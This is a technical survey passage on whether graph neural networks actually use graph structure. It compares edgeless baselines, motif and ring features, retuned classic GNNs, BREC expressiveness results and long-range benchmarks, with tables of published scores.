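On some data sets, the edges do not help. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) trained the same message-passing network twice, once on the original graphs and once with all the edges deleted. The network multiplies a node's own vector by one matrix and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another. Setting the second matrix to zero removes the effect of the edges, so including them cannot raise the approximation error. An earlier comparison by Errica and colleagues had also favoured models without edges, but those models had a different architecture, which could have explained the result.

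In a synthetic task, the labels depended only on the sum of the node features, and the edges were random. The network reached 94.5% test accuracy with the edges and 97.5% without them.

A linear example shows why gradient descent does not learn to ignore the edges. If every node has $r$ neighbours, a one-layer network with a sum readout computes

$$(w_1+r\,w_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i,$$

where $w_1$ multiplies a node's own features and $w_2$ those of its neighbours. Many pairs $w_1,w_2$ give the same output. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the smallest squared weights, which has $w_2=r\,w_1$. With five neighbours per node, the network therefore gives the neighbours' features five times the weight of the node's own, however much data it has.

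This solution is correct on every regular graph, where all nodes have the same number of neighbours. But in a 20-node star, the centre has 19 neighbours and each leaf has only one, so the centre counts $(1+5\cdot19)/(1+5)=16$ times as much as a leaf. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 100% on regular graphs to 75.9% on stars.

The next table compares a set network, which receives no edges, with two networks that do. It gives accuracy in per cent for the first four data sets. For ogbg-molhiv, a set of 41,127 molecules, the score is the probability that the network ranks a random molecule that inhibits HIV above a random one that does not. For ogbg-molpcba, which has 437,929 molecules, the score is average precision.

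| Data set | Set network | Message passing | Attention over neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 74.1 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| ENZYMES | 64.2 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| D&D | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| NCI1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| ogbg-molpcba | 15.0 | 20.5 | 29.1 |

The differences on PROTEINS are well within the spread between runs, but on ENZYMES and D&D the set network is clearly ahead of message passing. On the three small-molecule datasets, the edges help a great deal. Deleting edges provides a useful baseline, although it does not test expressive power beyond 1-WL. On the three protein datasets, beating ordinary message passing means little unless a network also beats the set network.

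The protein graphs may still contain useful information that the networks fail to use. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges between nodes with few neighbours, which made the degrees more equal, and marked the new edges so that the network could distinguish them from the original ones. This raised the accuracy of message passing from 73.1% to 75.5% on PROTEINS and from 76.5% to 80.1% on NCI1. The new edges are derived from the graph itself, so the gain does not depend on new information.

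### Gains from ring information on molecules

The most convincing improvements come from ZINC, where networks predict a solubility score for 12,000 molecules. Bouritsas and colleagues added ring counts to a message-passing network and kept it at about 100,000 parameters. The mean absolute error fell from 0.254 to 0.140 without bond types as input and from 0.209 to 0.115 with them. Both drops are far larger than the spread between runs.

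Separation is an unlikely explanation, because 1-WL already distinguishes nearly all the molecules in ZINC. The ring counts also supply useful features directly, so the network no longer has to learn to find the rings, as in the synthetic cycle-count experiment of Maskey and colleagues. The standard ZINC score subtracts a penalty for rings of more than six atoms, so the ring counts nearly provide part of the target.

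Which motif the network counts matters more than how well the counts tell nodes apart. Bouritsas and colleagues found that counting small paths and trees distinguished nodes much better than the original features and improved the fit to the training data, but test results did not follow the same trend. This suggests that telling nodes apart is not the main benefit of counting motifs. Counting rings gave a smaller generalisation gap than ordinary message passing and required less data.

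Motifs can also help by moving apart graphs that 1-WL already separates, as the margin results of Franks and colleagues show.

In *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Cellular*, Bodnar, Frasca and colleagues (2021) built a cellular network that keeps a vector for every atom, bond and ring. Atoms send messages to their bonds and bonds to their rings, and two bonds in the same ring exchange messages that include the ring's vector. The network reached an error of 0.094 on ZINC with about 100,000 parameters and 0.079 without that limit, so size accounts for some of its advantage over smaller networks. On ogbg-molhiv it scored 80.9, compared with 77.1 for GIN.

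One of Bodnar and colleagues' synthetic tests suggests that easier training is part of the reason. A node has to report the label of a marked node on the opposite side of a ring. A GIN with enough layers can represent the answer, but its accuracy began to fall at rings of 24 nodes, and on larger rings it eventually failed completely. Bodnar and colleagues suspect that such a deep network is hard to train. With only three layers, the cellular network did well on average even on large rings, because information can take a shortcut through the ring's vector.

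Improvements on the older, smaller data sets are much less reliable. Both groups followed a common procedure that divides the data into ten parts, tests on each part in turn and reports the highest average test accuracy of any training epoch, which leaves no separate test data. With this procedure, the published accuracy of GIN is 76.2% on PROTEINS and 82.7% on NCI1. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, who chose their settings on separate data, obtained 72.2% and 79.2%. The networks with motifs and rings improved on GIN by less than one point on these two data sets, while the change of procedure, perhaps together with other settings, changed GIN's accuracy by about four points.

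An exception is COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, where triangle counts raised accuracy from 80.2% to 85.5%. But one round of 1-WL already distinguishes all the distinct graphs in COLLAB, so this larger gain must come from something other than telling more graphs apart.

Adding motif counts to a fixed architecture is a fairer test than comparing unrelated networks, but it changes both which graphs the network can separate and which features it receives. A good control would add task-relevant features that message passing could already compute. If these features helped as much, the extra expressive power would not be needed to explain the gain.

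### Retuned message-passing networks

Poorly tuned baselines can also make a new architecture look better than it is. In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) retuned three older networks: GCN, GIN and GatedGCN, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message. They allowed up to 20 layers and added six standard components, including edge features, normalisation, skip connections and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They then compared these networks with graph transformers, in which every node can combine information from all the others.

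The retuned networks ranked among the top three on all 14 data sets and first on eight. The published results for GIN on ZINC show how much a baseline can vary:

| Network | Error on ZINC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GIN, original baseline | 0.526 | Luo and colleagues |
| GIN without bond types | 0.408 | Bouritsas and colleagues |
| GIN with bond types | 0.252 | Bodnar and colleagues |
| GIN retuned, without random-walk features | 0.123 | Luo and colleagues |
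| GIN retuned, with random-walk features | 0.065 | Luo and colleagues |
| Message passing with ring counts | 0.115 | Bouritsas and colleagues |
| Cellular network | 0.079 | Bodnar and colleagues |
| Best graph transformer | 0.057 | Luo and colleagues |

Without random-walk features, the retuned GIN is still limited by 1-WL, but it performs almost as well as the network with ring counts. However, the GIN has about 500,000 parameters, and a ring-count network of that size reached 0.101.

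The random-walk features give the probability that a random walk from a node returns to it after a given number of steps. In the two triangles, two of the eight three-step walks from a node return, so the probability is 1/4, while in the six-node ring it is 0. GIN with these features can therefore separate graphs that 1-WL cannot, so its result is not evidence that plain message passing is enough. Removing the features raised the error of all three retuned networks by at least two thirds. Information about rings and other local structure therefore appears to help on ZINC even after careful tuning.

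On other data sets, networks limited by 1-WL did best. GatedGCN had the highest accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR10, two sets of images converted to graphs. Luo and colleagues left random-walk features out of this network because these features made the results worse. On ogbg-ppa, a set of protein networks, GIN without random-walk features reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the best transformer. Removing the edge features from this GIN lowered its accuracy to 27.9%, so the input features mattered far more than the choice between message passing and attention.

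Some components mainly help training. On CLUSTER, where the task is to assign nodes to six groups, removing skip connections from the GCN lowered its accuracy from 77.1% to 16.5%, which is about chance. Skip connections do not let a message-passing network separate graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish, so the drop probably comes from optimisation error.

The losses from removing single components add up to more than the total improvement. On ogbg-molhiv, all the changes together raised the GCN's score by four points, from 76.1 to 80.1. Removing just one component lowered the score by 2.6 to 5.8 points, and the five separate losses total more than 21 points. The components depend on one another, and a network without one of them might need different settings to do its best. For the same reasons, a lower score after removing an expressive component does not by itself show that the component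 is necessary.

### Which graphs trained networks separate

The BREC benchmark directly measures whether a network can separate pairs of graphs. In *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, Wang and Zhang (2023) assembled 400 pairs that 1-WL cannot separate. For each pair, they trained a new network to make its outputs for the two graphs as different as possible. They then renumbered the nodes many times and counted the pair as separated only if a statistical test found a difference between the two graphs but none between renumbered copies of the same graph.

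The pairs come in four groups. Basic pairs are small, irregular graphs, and regular pairs are graphs whose nodes all have the same degree. Extension pairs fall between 1-WL and 2-WL in difficulty. CFI pairs come from a construction that can produce graphs $k$-WL cannot separate, for any chosen $k$. The table shows how many pairs each method separated. Wang and Zhang number the tests differently and call 2-WL "3-WL".

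| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-WL test itself | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| Matrix-multiplication network | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| I²-GNN, a subgraph network | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| Motif counts | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
| Random removal of nodes | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 |
| Graphormer, a graph transformer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

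The matrix-multiplication network matched the 2-WL test exactly on the first three groups, but it missed 37 of the 60 CFI pairs that 2-WL separates. These graphs have up to 198 nodes, so the network may have had too few layers. Wang and Zhang found that adding layers helps only up to a point, which suggests that training or numerical precision also limits performance.

More recently, *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a transformer that receives positional encodings, which are numbers describing each node's position in the graph. With one such encoding, the transformer separated every pair that the theory allows in the first three groups but did worse than 2-WL on the CFI pairs.

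Training can change how many graph pairs a network separates, even when the architecture stays the same. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compared two versions of a message-passing network with random node identifiers. The version that was also trained to make its output independent of the identifiers separated more pairs on BREC.

BREC comes closest to isolating expressive power, but the comparison between networks is not perfectly controlled because, as *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) points out, it sets no limit on the number of parameters. BREC also does not measure generalisation, because each network is tested on the pair it was trained on. Graphormer had the lowest score of any network on BREC, but its error of 0.122 on ZINC is less than half that of the GIN baseline with bond types. Plain message passing can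 match or beat transformers on real data, even though BREC is designed so that it would score zero.

### Long-range tasks and graph transformers

Graph transformers are supposed to have an advantage when a prediction depends on distant nodes. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues, 2022) introduced five data sets to test this, and transformers initially did much better than message-passing networks. *Where Did the Gap Go?* (Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues, 2023) retuned both kinds of network within the same limit of 500,000 parameters. The table gives average precision in per cent for predicting the functions of peptides (higher is better) and 100 times the error for predicting their structural properties (lower is better). GPS combines message passing with attention over all nodes.

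| Network | Functions, original | Functions, retuned | Structure, original | Structure, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.3 | 68.6 | 35.0 | 24.6 |
| GatedGCN | 60.7 | 67.7 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| GPS | 65.4 | 65.3 | 25.0 | 25.1 |

On the structural task, nearly all the improvement came from replacing the linear function after the readout with a two-layer network. With sum or mean pooling, a linear function can only add up separate contributions from the nodes, so it cannot compute a nonlinear function of the whole graph's properties. The original GCN therefore lacked expressive power in its last step, a problem unrelated to 1-WL or distant nodes.

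This result also affects the evidence on vanishing gradients. On the structural task, the retuned GCN's error of 24.6 is lower than the 25.8 that Arroyo and colleagues reached with the help of messages from distant nodes. On the functional task, Luo and colleagues later raised the GCN's score to 72.6, slightly above the 72.1 of Arroyo and colleagues' full network.

After the retuning by Tönshoff and colleagues, transformers kept a clear lead only on PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP, where the task is to label small regions of images. GPS scored 44.4 and 38.8 on these data sets, compared with 38.8 and 29.2 for GatedGCN. Luo and colleagues then raised GatedGCN's scores to 42.6 and 38.0, which removed most of that lead too.

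The original results on PascalVOC-SP are another case in which a wider generalisation gap went with better predictions. On one version of the data, a transformer scored 0.56 in training and 0.30 on test images, while a GCN scored 0.15 and 0.13. The GCN's main problem was underfitting, perhaps partly because the input features had very different scales. Tönshoff and colleagues found that normalising the features helped every network they tested.

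They also found an error in the evaluation of the fifth data set, where the task is to predict which atoms far apart in a molecule's graph are close together in space. The score depends on how highly a network ranks a correct atom among the alternatives, but the published code counted other correct atoms as wrong alternatives. Correcting this raised the scores by about three points without changing the predictions. Excluding pairs of an atom with itself added about ten more points and moved GPS from behind the message-passing networks to slightly ahead of them.

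It is also unclear how much these tasks depend on distant nodes. Tönshoff and colleagues conclude that either most of them do not require long-range information or transformers are no better at using it. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark scores alone do not reliably show that an architecture handles long distances. The paper defines a measure of the range over which nodes influence one another, checks it on synthetic tasks and applies it to common data sets and architectures. Such a measure can show whether a network that scores well uses distant nodes.
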